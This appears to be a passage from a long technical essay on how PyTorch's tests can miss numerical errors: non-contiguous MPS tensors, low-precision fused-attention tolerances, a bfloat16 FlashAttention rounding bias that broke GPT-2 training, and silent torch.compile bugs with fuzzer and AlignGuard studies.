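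Before Simon submitted a correction, another contributor had tried to fix the same problem in PyTorch's *Fix random_mps_impl to accept non-contiguous tensors*. A reviewer approved that attempt, but the merge stopped when a test job on macOS 12 failed. The contributor had also removed a test that expected bernoulli to raise an error when several elements share one memory location, reasoning that the operator now accepted non-contiguous tensors. When a reviewer asked about the removal, the contributor put the case back as a test that should pass.

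The reviewer was right to ask, because non-contiguous tensors and tensors whose elements share memory need different treatment. A transposed tensor is non-contiguous, but each element still has its own memory location, so PyTorch can store all the random numbers. If ten elements share one location, PyTorch can keep only one of the ten numbers.

Tests can't check random operators by comparing values with the CPU, because the two devices produce different numbers. They can instead check properties that any correct result should have. A test that fills a non-contiguous tensor of zeros with `normal_` and requires most elements to change would have caught this bug. Checking the mean and spread of a larger sample would also catch some errors in the distribution.

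Developers had fixed a related bug before either of these. According to PyTorch's *[MPS] Fix fill_ where input tensor has a storage offset*, the in-place operator fill_ gave wrong results on a slice of a tensor, apparently because it wrote to separate memory. Simon suspects that other MPS operators have the same problem, since each one that writes through Placeholder has to copy its own result back. If Placeholder tracked which tensors were outputs, it could copy the results back for every operator. Until it does, each of these operators needs its own test with a non-contiguous target.

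### Layout bugs in the rest of PyTorch

Layout errors also occur outside Apple's GPUs. In *A Study of Data-Path Bugs in PyTorch*, Rongon, Cao and Zhang examined 3,089 closed issues from 2017 to 2024 about how PyTorch stores, allocates and loads data. They identified 101 bugs and studied the 73 that had at least one patch. Non-contiguity bugs were the largest group of memory bugs, at 30.2 percent. Seven of these caused crashes, two caused other runtime errors, and four silently produced wrong results.

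The percentages are rough because they come from only 13 bugs. The share of silent errors is probably too low, because users are more likely to notice and report a crash than a slightly wrong number.

Rongon and colleagues also examined 29 non-contiguity bugs from 2020 to 2024 in more detail, and 15 of them involved computations on Nvidia GPUs. The reports they cite include wrong results from householder_product and from kthvalue on a GPU, and wrong gradients from masked_select. Developers resolved nine of the 29 by converting the tensor to a contiguous layout. In some cases PyTorch now makes the conversion itself, but in others the developers asked users to do it, so those operators can still fail for someone who doesn't know about the problem.

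PyTorch doesn't make every tensor contiguous, because moving the numbers takes time. Simon measured 1.9 milliseconds for a copy that kept a tensor's transposed layout and 4.4 milliseconds for one that rearranged it. The conversion can still save time overall if later steps run faster. When Rongon and colleagues kept images contiguous through a series of crops, flips and other changes, the total time fell from 40 to 23 seconds.

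### When both devices run the same code

For addcmul, an Apple GPU is a better check on the CPU than an Nvidia GPU is, even though the Apple backend is less mature, because the CPU and Nvidia GPUs use the same function.

Other operators have no MPS version, and PyTorch can run some of them on the CPU instead. Comments in the exception lists mention operators that passed on older versions of macOS because of this fallback. In these cases the test compares the CPU with itself, so it would pass even if the operator returned wrong results.

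| location of the error | results on CPU and MPS | a check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| the MPS kernel | different, if a sample triggers the error | the comparison with the CPU |
| a backward formula that both devices use | the same | gradcheck in float64 on the CPU |
| an operator that runs on the CPU in both cases | the same | a comparison with NumPy |
| the optimizer's Python code | the same | a step calculated by hand |

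A deliberate change to an MPS kernel would fail the comparison if it moved the output beyond the tolerance on at least one sample and no exception covered the test. A reviewer needs an outside reference to check a change to code that both devices use.

Adam's first step is easy to predict. After Adam scales up the two averages, exp_avg equals the gradient g and exp_avg_sq equals g². The weight changes by lr·g / |g|, apart from the tiny constant in the denominator, so every weight with a non-zero gradient should move by almost exactly the learning rate. Simon's encoder had 589,824 weights, and 11.5 percent of the gradients were non-zero. With a learning rate of 0.001, about 68,000 weights should have moved by 0.001 in the first step, but none moved.

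## Low-precision kernels: half precision, bfloat16 and fused attention

Simon's bug affected the kernels for one kind of device, but kernels can also differ by dtype on a single device. People train large networks mostly in float16 (half precision) and bfloat16, so passing gradcheck in float64 may provide no evidence about the kernels they use.

### One attention function, several programs

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. Each position has a query, a key and a value, which are rows of three matrices Q, K and V. The calculation is

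S = α·QKᵀ

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

where α is a scaling factor. Softmax turns each row of scores in S into positive weights that add up to 1, so each row of the output O is a weighted average of the rows of V.

For a text of 2,048 positions, S and P have about 4 million entries each. FlashAttention, a widely used algorithm, avoids storing them by working through Q, K and V in blocks and doing all three steps in one kernel, called a fused kernel.

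PyTorch puts several attention programs behind one function, scaled_dot_product_attention. PyTorch's *SDPBackend* lists a math backend, which runs the steps as separate operations, and fused backends that include FlashAttention, a memory-efficient kernel and one from Nvidia's cuDNN library. A test in PyTorch's *test_transformers.py* checks which backend PyTorch picks. In version 2.9, the usual choices on an Nvidia GPU are:

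| dtype | program |
|---|---|
| float16 | cuDNN on some recent GPUs such as the H100, otherwise FlashAttention |
| float32 | the memory-efficient kernel |
| float64 | the math backend |

Running gradcheck on this function in float64 therefore tests the math backend. The check would pass even if FlashAttention's backward pass returned only zeros. Converting the inputs doesn't help, because the FlashAttention kernel accepts only 16-bit formats. An attention operator that PyTorch added in version 2.10 also supports only float16 and bfloat16, so gradcheck can't test it at all with its default settings.

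The set of kernels also changes between releases. Version 2.11 added a FlashAttention-4 backend to FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for customised attention, and a new path for float16 matrix products on CPUs, according to PyTorch (2026). Such an update can change the arithmetic a model runs even if the model's code stays the same.

### Fewer digits inside a kernel

A tensor's dtype doesn't fully determine how precisely a kernel calculates, because the kernel may drop digits from its inputs or add up products in a coarser format than expected. NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* gives the sizes of the main formats, and the table's last column follows from those sizes. The table also includes E4M3, a common version of the 8-bit format FP8.

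| format | exponent bits | mantissa bits | gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |

TF32 is an Nvidia mode that uses only the first 10 mantissa bits of float32 inputs, so even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can change its values. The result is still a float32 tensor, according to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.set_float32_matmul_precision*, so a test whose name ends in float32 may have run with or without TF32.

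Matrix products on 16-bit inputs usually sum their terms in float32, but some GPUs may round partial sums to 16 bits for speed. Suppose a kernel splits a long sum into two parts that come to 70,000 and −60,000. The total, 10,000, fits in float16, but 70,000 doesn't, so rounding the parts to float16 before adding them gives infinity.

PyTorch documents these switches:

| setting | default | effect of changing it |
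|---|---|---|
| torch.backends.cuda.matmul.fp32_precision | full float32 | "tf32" allows TF32 in matrix products |
| torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision | TF32 | "ieee" restores full float32 in convolutions |
| torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_fp16_reduced_precision_reduction | on | False keeps partial sums out of float16 |
| torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction | on | False keeps partial sums out of bfloat16 |
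| torch.backends.cuda.allow_fp16_bf16_reduction_math_sdp | off | True lets the math backend of attention keep 16-bit intermediate results |

The settings for partial sums permit lower precision but don't require it. In the forum thread *Slow fp16 GEMM on 4090*, a user measured 169 trillion operations per second with the float16 setting on. That is close to the RTX 4090's documented speed with float32 sums and half its speed with float16 sums, so the GPU was evidently still adding in float32. The hardware generation matters too. According to PyTorch's *Disable reduced precision reductions for fp16 GEMMs*, when the developers first added a switch for float16 sums, their test without the switch failed on Nvidia's Volta GPUs but passed on the older Pascal and the newer Ampere.

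A test therefore covers one combination of settings and hardware. An older version of PyTorch's *test matmul cuda* turns TF32 off before its matrix tests, which makes the comparison stricter but leaves the TF32 path to other tests. PyTorch's *common_cuda.py* provides a decorator that runs a test twice, with TF32 on and with it off, and uses a looser tolerance for the TF32 run.

FP8 needs much looser tolerances. PyTorch's *test_matrix_ops.py* compares an FP8 matrix product with a bfloat16 one, using an absolute tolerance of 1.5 and a relative tolerance of 7 percent. On four GPUs, each entry of the product is the sum of 64 products of random numbers and typically has a magnitude of about 8. If the correct value is 8, the test allows an error of up to 1.5 + 0.07·8 = 2.06, or 26 percent.

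Much of that allowance covers the error from rounding the inputs to FP8, which the kernel doesn't cause. Another FP8 test, in *test matmul cuda*, excludes this error by calculating the expected result in float32 from the rounded inputs. But it multiplies by an identity matrix, so each sum has only one non-zero term and the test barely checks accumulation.

Accumulation in FP8 can produce large errors. In *H200 bug reporting*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user added about 2.1 million products, each equal to 2⁻¹⁸. The sum should be about 8, but PyTorch returned 4 with its fast-accumulation option on. Once the running sum reached 4, each new product was probably too small to change it, just as adding 1 to 256 has no effect in bfloat16. A test that sums many equal numbers would catch this, and the correct answer is easy to work out by hand.

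### How PyTorch tests fused attention

Since gradcheck can't check the 16-bit kernels, test_transformers.py compares their outputs and gradients with those of the math backend. One test runs FlashAttention on sequences of four positions and compares its gradients with those computed in float64. It allows a difference of up to 0.007 plus 0.7 percent of the float64 value in bfloat16, and a tenth of that in float16.

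A larger test tries many shapes and doesn't use a fixed tolerance. It runs attention three times on the same 16-bit numbers: with FlashAttention, with the math backend in the same dtype, and with the math backend in float32. It treats the float32 result as correct and measures the largest absolute error of each 16-bit result. FlashAttention passes if

its largest error ≤ max(0.00001, factor · largest error of the 16-bit math result)

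Suppose the correct output is a single number, 0.6. The nearest bfloat16 number is 0.6016, so the math backend's error is 0.0016. With a factor of 4, FlashAttention's error may be up to 0.0063, so a result of 0.6055 passes and 0.6094 fails.

This rule adapts to the dtype and to the size of the numbers, so the developers don't have to choose a tolerance for every shape. But one threshold applies to the whole tensor, and an element close to zero gets the same allowance as the largest. The factors also vary widely:

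| result | FlashAttention, Nvidia | memory-efficient kernel, Nvidia | FlashAttention, AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| output | 4 | 3 | 5 to 6 |
| gradient of the queries | 180 | 150 | 360 to 1,550 |
| gradient of the keys | 16 | 25 | 45 to 190 |
| gradient of the values | 4 | 8.5 | 6 |

By default, the math backend converts 16-bit inputs to float32, calculates in float32 and rounds the final result. Its error in bfloat16 is therefore little more than that last rounding, which is at most about 0.4 percent of the largest gradient. Multiplying this error by 180 allows a difference of up to 70 percent of the largest gradient. By the same estimate, a query gradient of all zeros would pass with AMD's factor of 1,550. The small test with the fixed tolerance should catch an error that large.

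The developers presumably set these factors from measured errors. In Nvidia's internal tests, an earlier tolerance for the memory-efficient kernel was too low for some setups with H100, A16 and A40 GPUs, according to PyTorch's *Fix test_mem_efficient_attention_vs_math_ref_grads tolerance from test_transformers.py*. A reviewer can ask for the measured errors behind a factor and the shapes that need it, so that other shapes can keep a smaller factor.

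A more precise reference would also help. The test has a decorator, tf32_enabled, which, judging by its name, lets the float32 reference use TF32. When the test runs on float16, the inputs to the reference's matrix products would then have no more mantissa bits than float16 itself. The corresponding test of the memory-efficient kernel uses a float64 reference.

The FlashAttention test covers far more shapes than an OpInfo entry does. It has 6,912 combinations of settings, with up to 2,048 positions, and skips 2,880 combinations that the kernel doesn't support. PyTorch's *Add expanded autograd testing for fused kernels* reports that introducing this kind of sweep exposed an illegal memory access in the memory-efficient kernel on one type of GPU.

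However, the test skips the whole FlashAttention sweep on GPUs of compute capability 8.6, 8.7 and 8.9, which include the RTX 4090. A condition meant to skip only large vectors on certain Nvidia models is missing brackets, as in test_numpy_ref, so it skips every vector size on these GPUs. Brackets around the first two device checks would restore the smaller sizes. The sweep does run on the A100 and H100.

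The input values also vary less than the shapes. The queries, keys, values and incoming gradients are all random numbers between 0 and 1, so an error that affects only negative inputs would go undetected. Some other attention tests use both positive and negative numbers, but usually with fewer shapes.

### A training run that failed after thousands of steps

For more than two years, users reported that when they trained GPT-2 with FlashAttention in bfloat16, the loss could fall normally for several thousand steps and then shoot up. Switching to standard attention or float32 avoided the problem but slowed training. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced the failure to rounding errors that mostly had the same sign.

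They trained a 12-layer model on four A100 GPUs and recorded the exact order of the training data, so that every later run saw the same text. They then replaced one part of the calculation at a time:

| change | training |
|---|---|
| process the whole matrices at once, without blocks | failed |
| use FlashAttention only in layer 2 | failed |
| use standard attention only in layer 2 | stable |
| calculate the output O in float32 | stable |
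| calculate O in float32 for six of the 12 attention heads | stable |
| calculate δ by a different but equivalent formula | stable |

For each position, the backward pass uses a value δ. FlashAttention calculates it by multiplying each element of the attention output O by its gradient and adding up the products, which is convenient because O is already in memory. An equivalent formula uses the attention weights P and their gradients instead, which avoids the rounding error in O.

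These substitutions are strong evidence that the rounding of O caused the failure. In exact arithmetic the two formulas for δ are equal, so either would pass gradcheck in float64, and a pull request that replaced one with the other would look harmless.

### Why the rounding had a direction

FlashAttention subtracts the largest score in each row before applying exp, so that softmax doesn't overflow. The largest weight is then exp(0) = 1, and the kernel divides by the sum of the weights at the end. If several positions share the largest score, each has a weight of exactly 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves their values unchanged, so the kernel adds up the original bfloat16 values, which have only 7 mantissa bits.

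Bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.015625 apart, and those between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart. When two numbers from the lower range add up to more than 4, the sum is therefore either a bfloat16 number or exactly halfway between two of them. Such ties round up about as often as down, so on average the errors would cancel.

But the kernel also adds small contributions from other positions. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, nearly all values were negative, so these contributions pushed each tie slightly further below zero. The kernel then rounded every tie away from zero.

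In the worked example, the exact sum was −4.70399. The two nearest bfloat16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and the halfway point between them is −4.703125. The sum was just past the halfway point, so it rounded to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. If the two large numbers had added up to a bfloat16 number, rounding would have removed only the small contribution, an error of about +0.0009. If both cases are equally common, the average error is about −0.007.

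With weights below 1, the products have many more non-zero digits. Their sums then rarely fall almost exactly on a rounding tie, and the rounding errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

### How the error built up

The incoming gradient dO was also negative in the features with the largest errors. A negative error times a negative gradient is positive, so δ came out too large. Qiu and Yao showed that the resulting error in the gradient of the query weights, the matrix that produces Q from the layer's input X, is

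α · Σ (error in δ at position t) · (row t of PK)ᵀ(row t of X)

Each position contributes a matrix, scaled by its error in δ. These matrices looked much alike across positions and training steps, so their sum could grow large, whereas unrelated matrices would have had a fairly small sum. The total error in δ was also consistently positive over the 100 steps examined shortly before the failure. The error therefore moved the weights in nearly the same direction at each step, until the weights and the layer's outputs grew abnormally large and the loss exploded.

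The fix changes how the kernel calculates softmax. Subtracting the same constant from every score in a row leaves the final weights unchanged, so the kernel can subtract one that avoids weights of exactly 1 before the final division. When the largest score m occurs more than once, the modified kernel subtracts β·m if m is positive, with β between 2 and 8, and 0 if m is negative. With m = 3 and β = 2, the largest weight before the division is exp(3 − 6) ≈ 0.05 instead of 1.

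Subtracting a small fixed constant from every row didn't work, because it always rounded the weights in the same direction. With the conditional version and β = 2, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without failure under two different optimizers. A medium-sized one trained for 100,000 steps.

The fix changes nothing in exact arithmetic, so its success strongly supports the rounding explanation. The evidence that the error matrices are similar comes from a few selected positions and steps. Qiu and Yao saw consistent results on three kinds of hardware. They also saw similar patterns in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, but didn't show that it would fail. They caution that FP8 and other architectures need separate study.

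### Random error and constant bias

A small error with a constant sign can add up to more than a larger error with a random sign. Suppose a kernel's error is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. After n independent calls, the errors partly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.01·√n. A constant error of +0.001 adds up to 0.001·n, which is larger once n exceeds 100.

| calls | random error of ±0.01 | constant error of +0.001 |
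|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The constant error is ten times smaller in a single call but ten times larger after 10,000 calls. These totals illustrate how errors add up. They don't predict a model's behaviour, because later updates in real training may correct some of the error.

For a result of 1, PyTorch's default bfloat16 tolerance is 0.016, so both errors pass. Tightening it to 0.005 would reject the harmless random error and still accept the constant one. The attention tests have the same problem because they take the absolute value of each error, which discards its sign. A bias of this size would therefore pass whether it was accidental or deliberate.

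### Averaging the signed errors

The fastest way to find a bias is to average the signed errors. The attention tests already calculate both the fused result and a more precise one, so this needs only one more pass over the numbers. If the errors are independent and unbiased, with a typical size of σ, the average of N of them has a typical size of σ/√N. A bias of σ/10 is three times that size with 900 elements, and a bias of σ/100 is three times that size with 90,000. The output in the largest attention tests has more than 16 million elements.

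A plain average of the errors can still miss the GPT-2 bias. The error was negative where the values were negative and would presumably be positive where they were positive, so the two could cancel. A tester can also count each error as positive if it moves the result away from zero, and average each feature separately. The plain average remains useful because the TF32 hardware on AMD's MI300 rounds down regardless of sign. Because of this known bias, the test has to compare a new kernel with the usual one on the same hardware instead of requiring an average of zero.

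The test inputs also have to trigger the bias. Saving Q, K, V and the incoming gradient from a real training run would supply repeated maxima and features with mostly negative values. This takes some storage, and someone has to refresh the saved tensors when models change.

### Comparing with float64

Computing the reference in float64 makes its rounding error negligible. The tester should convert the 16-bit inputs to float64 after rounding them, so that both calculations start from the same numbers. The main drawbacks are the extra time and memory. For eight texts of 2,048 positions and four heads, the matrix P alone takes about 1.1 gigabytes in float64, and the backward pass needs several matrices of that size. PyTorch already skips the 2,048-position cases on GPUs with less than 40 gigabytes of memory.

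Even with a better reference, a test doesn't reveal a bias if it discards the sign of the errors. One of PyTorch's checks on whole models does this by using the root-mean-square error. In a case that PyTorch records, a model with bfloat16 attention had an error of 0.00151 relative to the float64 result, compared with 0.00046 for the ordinary bfloat16 version. This exceeded the permitted factor of 3, and the developers raised the tolerance. The model's output had only two numbers, far too few to distinguish a bias from ordinary rounding. Averaging the signed errors in the attention layer's own output would have used much more data.

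### Comparing training runs

Training the same model with two kernels tests what users care about most, but it takes a lot of compute. The GPT-2 failure appeared only after more than 6,000 steps of 524,288 tokens (pieces of text) each, or over 3 billion tokens, and a comparison needs a second run at higher precision. Both runs should use the same data in the same order. Deterministic kernels also help, such as the FlexAttention backward path that PyTorch 2.13 added for Nvidia GPUs.

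Comparing individual numbers is of little use in a deep model. In a forum thread, *Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a user compared two of PyTorch's attention functions at each layer of a model. In the first layer, 0.1 percent of the elements differed by more than the tolerance, and in the last layer 40 to 62 percent did. Differences caused by either ordinary rounding or a bug can grow this way. The loss over many steps is easier to interpret.

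One pair of runs may not be enough to reveal a failure. Qiu and Yao cite a finding by Lee and colleagues that about 10 percent of GPT-2 training runs in pure bfloat16 failed, while none in TF32 did. If each run independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Monitoring a run can give an earlier warning. In the GPT-2 case, the number of rows with repeated maxima started to rise before the loss exploded. The spectral norm of the query weights, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, also became unusually large in a few heads. With a checkpoint from that period, a tester can measure the signed error in δ over 100 steps, which takes about 52 million tokens instead of 3 billion.

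## Compiled code: 116 silent errors in torch.compile

PyTorch's developers can test the kernels that come with a release before they publish it. But torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, generates new kernels while the user's program runs. These kernels depend on the user's model, so no test suite can run all of them in advance. *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)* (ezyang, 2025) reports that torch.compile typically makes a program 1.5 to 2 times as fast, so anyone who pays for a long training run has a strong reason to use it.

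### From Python code to generated kernels

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stages of torch.compile. TorchDynamo, the front end, reads the program's bytecode (the instructions that Python executes) and records the tensor operations as a graph. The compiler then splits large operators in the graph into simpler ones (decomposition) and replaces in-place operators with versions that return a new tensor (functionalization). TorchInductor, the back end, merges neighbouring operations into fused kernels, which it writes in C++ for CPUs and in the Triton language for GPUs. Other compilers, such as GCC, turn the result into machine code.

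Fusion can change results even when the compiler has no bug. When eager mode adds 1 to 256 twice in bfloat16, the result stays at 256. A fused kernel can keep the intermediate sum in float32 and round only at the end, which gives the more accurate result of 258.

PyTorch saves the compiled code with guards, which are conditions for reusing it, such as an input having a certain shape. If a guard fails, PyTorch compiles a new version. After a certain number of recompilations, it stops recompiling and runs the function in eager mode. PyTorch's *Dynamo Isolate Recompiles for torch.compile* (2026) shows how to set this limit separately for each compiled function.

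The limit can weaken a test without making it fail. Suppose the limit is 2 and a test calls one compiled function with ten inputs that each need new code. The first three calls run compiled code, but the other seven run in eager mode, so for those inputs the test compares eager mode with itself. Clearing the saved code between inputs avoids this.

PyTorch 2.13 also has a prototype that gives TorchInductor a second way to generate fast GPU kernels, besides Triton, and tests of the Triton kernels don't cover kernels generated this way.

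### OpInfo samples in compiled code

PyTorch's *test_torchinductor_opinfo.py* runs the registry's operators through the compiler. It imports the OpInfo entries and a comparison function from the compiler's own tests.

The file has its own lists of expected failures, separate from the skips in the entries. One setting makes PyTorch collect the failures from a run and print them as a finished list, with the dtypes and shortened error messages. This saves work, but it makes it easy to accept a new failure without investigating it. A reviewer can ask what causes the failure for each operator or dtype that a pull request adds to the lists. The list names include "single_sample", which suggests that at least some of these tests use only one sample per operator.

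Testing operators one at a time misses errors that appear only when operators are combined. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) gives an example that applies softmax, then sum, then floor, which rounds down to a whole number. The weights from softmax add up to 1 in exact arithmetic, so the compiler replaced the sum with the constant 1. But in float32 the sum can be 0.99999994, which eager mode rounds down to 0, while the compiled program returns 1. Separate tests of softmax, sum and floor would all pass, and so would a test of the first two together, because the difference before rounding is far below the tolerance.

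The fuzzer that produced that example found 25 bugs in three compilers. The researchers traced nine of the PyTorch bugs to a component, and all nine were in TorchInductor.

Other compiler tests check the captured graph without generating kernels from it. In an older version of PyTorch's *test aotdispatch*, a helper function compares the outputs and gradients of the original function with those of the traced one. To get the gradients, it differentiates the sum of the outputs. For softmax, that sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and a backward pass that returned twice the correct gradient would still pass the test. Multiplying the outputs by random numbers before adding them would reveal the error.

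### From 2,542 reports to 116 bugs

Li and colleagues searched PyTorch's issue tracker for closed reports from April 2023 to April 2025 that mentioned torch.compile. They then read the reports and removed those that didn't describe a confirmed silent error with a known cause:

| reason for exclusion | removed | remaining |
|---|---|---|
| feature request or general question | 581 | 1,961 |
| no bug in torch.compile | 379 | 1,582 |
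| crash or other problem, with no incorrect output | 1,329 | 253 |
| not confirmed by the developers | 93 | 160 |
| duplicate | 34 | 126 |
| unclear cause | 10 | 116 |

Because the search covered only closed reports, the study leaves out errors that developers had confirmed but not yet fixed.

Silent errors are a large part of what the developers consider urgent. Of 296 high-priority reports in the last of those two years, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of these described incorrect outputs. Debian's *Bug#1116540* (2025) lists one mismatch under a public security vulnerability number, CVE-2025-46150, though the entry doesn't describe an attack. Before version 2.7.0, the pooling operator FractionalMaxPool2d gave inconsistent results under torch.compile.

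Li and colleagues sorted the bugs by the part of the compiler that went wrong:

| type | what went wrong | bugs | share |
|---|---|---|---|
| graph | capturing the program | 18 | 15.5% |
| graph | reusing a saved graph | 5 | 4.3% |
| operator | rewriting or combining operators | 21 | 18.1% |
| operator | generating low-level code | 23 | 19.8% |
| memory | handling in-place operations | 25 | 21.6% |
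| memory | handling memory layouts | 14 | 12.1% |
| other | compiler settings, precision, external libraries | 10 | 8.6% |

Half of the bugs in the last row came from settings. In one case, torch.compile passed GCC a flag that permits unsafe math shortcuts, so the compiled C++ rounded differently from eager mode. No kernel's source code was wrong. Reviewers therefore need to treat a change to a compiler flag as a numerical change and rerun the numerical tests.

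According to PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting*, code the compiler doesn't support should only make a program slower. In four of the 18 capture bugs, the compiler instead left the unsupported call out of the graph and returned a wrong result.

### Why in-place operations cause so many errors

In eager mode, when an in-place operator overwrites a tensor, every other tensor that shares its memory gets the new values too. The compiler replaces the in-place operator, so it has to work out which other tensors should change. Of the 25 in-place bugs, 17 came from mistakes in this step and eight from faulty optimisations of the in-place operations.

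Some of these bugs made compiled programs lose a connection between tensors. In one, a tensor y consisted of sliding windows over x and shared x's memory. Replacing the elements of y with their absolute values should have changed x too, but the compiled program changed only y.

The compiler can also connect tensors that should be separate. Li and colleagues later found a high-priority bug in a program that doubles a tensor x, joins it to a tensor y to make c, and swaps the first two columns of c. It then adds x to those two columns. In eager mode, joining tensors copies them, so the swap doesn't affect x. With x = [[0, 1], [2, 3]] at the start, the results were:

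| | eager mode | compiled |
|---|---|---|
| first two columns of c after the swap | [[2, 0], [6, 4]] | [[2, 0], [6, 4]] |
| x at the final addition | [[0, 2], [4, 6]] | apparently [[2, 0], [6, 4]] |
| output | [[2, 2], [10, 10]] | [[4, 0], [12, 8]] |

The wrong output is exactly what the program would give if the swap had also changed x. The compiler likely stored x inside the memory for c to avoid a copy, which is safe only if nothing overwrites that part of c while the program still needs x.

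An in-place operator on an ordinary tensor usually isn't enough to trigger such bugs. A useful test creates a second tensor that shares the first one's memory, for example by slicing or reshaping, then changes one of them. It compares every tensor involved, including the inputs, with eager mode, because checking only the returned value could miss a change that the compiler failed to pass on.

### A graph that PyTorch reused too long

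One bug appears only after several calls. The model contains the tensor [2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7] and a counter that starts at −1. Each call adds 1 to the counter and returns the element at that position, so six calls should return

[2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7]

The compiled model returned

[2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5]

The guards didn't track the counter properly. On the fifth call, the model should have returned the element at position 4, but PyTorch reused an outdated graph, apparently one with position 3 built in. The sixth call used the same graph.

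Most compiler fuzzers run each compiled model once, but this model's first four calls return the right answers. More random inputs wouldn't help, because the model takes no input. A tester has to call the model repeatedly and compare both the output and the counter after each call. The eager and compiled versions need separate copies of the model, because otherwise calling one would change the other's counter.

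The same procedure would reveal a deliberate change that takes effect only after a model's internal state has changed, if the test reaches that state. A realistic test of a language model would generate a long text, because the model stores information about earlier tokens as it generates new ones.

### The missing case in polygamma

The polygamma function of order n is the nth derivative of the digamma function, which is itself the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For n ≥ 1 and positive x, it equals

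(−1)ⁿ⁺¹ · n! · Σ 1/(x + k)ⁿ⁺¹

where k runs from 0 to infinity. At n = 1 and x = 1, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.645. Order 1 also has its own name, trigamma, and PyTorch has a dedicated function for it. The C++ code that torch.compile generated didn't use that function:

| order | generated code before the fix | after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | digamma | digamma |
| 1 | general polygamma | trigamma |
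| 2 or more | general polygamma | general polygamma |

The general function is mathematically correct for order 1 but less numerically stable, so the compiled model had larger errors. A reviewer who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong, and a coverage report wouldn't reveal the problem because the faulty code had no branch for order 1. Comparing the special cases in the eager kernel with those in the generated code would reveal it, as would a float64 reference calculation at n = 1 over a wide range of x.

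Each of the 23 bugs in low-level code generation needed only one operator to trigger it. Thirteen appeared with extreme values or very large tensors, and ten at boundaries such as infinite values or particular settings. Another 11 bugs, in the rewriting stage, needed only one operator with an unusual setting or input. OpInfo's approach could therefore have caught at least 34 of the 116 bugs, or 29 percent, if the samples had included the right cases and the tolerances had been small enough.

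### What five fuzzers detected

Li and colleagues tested five existing fuzzers on 77 of the reproducible bugs with known fixes. A fuzzer counted as detecting a bug if one of its test programs gave a wrong result before the fix and a correct one afterwards. This rule avoids crediting a fuzzer for an unrelated error in the same operator.

Together, the five detected 26 bugs, or 33.8 percent:

| type | bugs tested | detected |
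|---|---|---|
| graph | 15 | 0 |
| operator | 33 | 17 |
| memory | 22 | 6 |
| other | 7 | 3 |

NeuRI and WhiteFox found 12 each, DeepConstr six, and Opera and NNSmith four each. WhiteFox uses a language model to read the compiler's optimisation code and write programs that should trigger it. It found three operator bugs that needed a particular sequence, and the other four found none.

The fuzzers had usually tried the operators involved in the bugs they missed. Every fuzzer missed the same 11 in-place bugs, although the fuzzers' programs included every in-place operator involved except one custom kernel. They hadn't applied those operators to tensors that shared memory in the ways needed to trigger the bugs. Of the 16 operator bugs they missed, 13 could be triggered by a single operator with unusual values or settings. Any test that ran the model once and compared it with eager mode would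 have missed four of the graph bugs.

The detection rate might be lower for unknown bugs. Developers had already found and fixed every bug in the benchmark, and earlier runs of the same fuzzers may have led to some of the bug reports.

The same tests would check a deliberate change to a graph-rewriting rule. They would catch it only if one of them contained a sequence of operations that triggers the rule, and the result then differed from eager mode's by more than the tolerance. A reviewer can require a test that triggers each new rule, and can also run a collection of real models with the rule on and off.

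### Changing tests that already pass

Li and colleagues then built AlignGuard, which uses language models to turn old bug reports into rules for changing existing tests. For example, a rule might add an in-place operation on a tensor that shares memory with another. They started with 341 passing tests from the compiler's main test file in PyTorch 2.8.

AlignGuard found 23 new silent errors, which concerned memory (12), operators (7), graphs (3) and precision (1). PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23, marked 14 as high priority and had fixed ten by the time of the paper. This total can't be compared with the fuzzers' 26, because the fuzzers had to detect known bugs, while AlignGuard searched for unknown ones. Still, the results show that small changes to PyTorch's own tests could expose errors that the developers considered serious.

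In one of the new bugs, the compiled program added 1 to the complex number 1 and returned 2 + i instead of 2. In another, the compiled program used a different random-number generator from eager mode if the input was non-contiguous and had 16 or more elements. A 3×5 sample has only 15 elements, so it would not trigger this bug.

### Python references with two jobs

PyTorch compares some of its operators with Python references that are also decompositions, which torch.compile can use in place of the original operators. An error in one of these references can change a compiled model's results, whereas an error in an ordinary reference would only make a test less reliable.

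In the forum thread *Addressing Test hole for PrimTorch decomposition operators*, a contributor fixing a mismatch between eager and compiled results noticed that some groups of OpInfo entries left out the Python references. PyTorch uses these groups to choose operators for tests such as the reduction tests, so those tests ran on the eager operators but not on their Python counterparts.

When the contributor included the references, several tests failed. Most of the failures came from the test definitions, where the references lacked skips that the eager operators had. One looked like a real bug, in which the references for Fourier transforms treated empty tensors inconsistently. A developer welcomed further fixes but said nobody was really in charge of this area.

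Adding the references to every group would close the gap, but copying the eager operators' skips too could reopen part of it, because a skip may be there for a fault in the eager kernel that the Python version doesn't have.

### Compiled training runs

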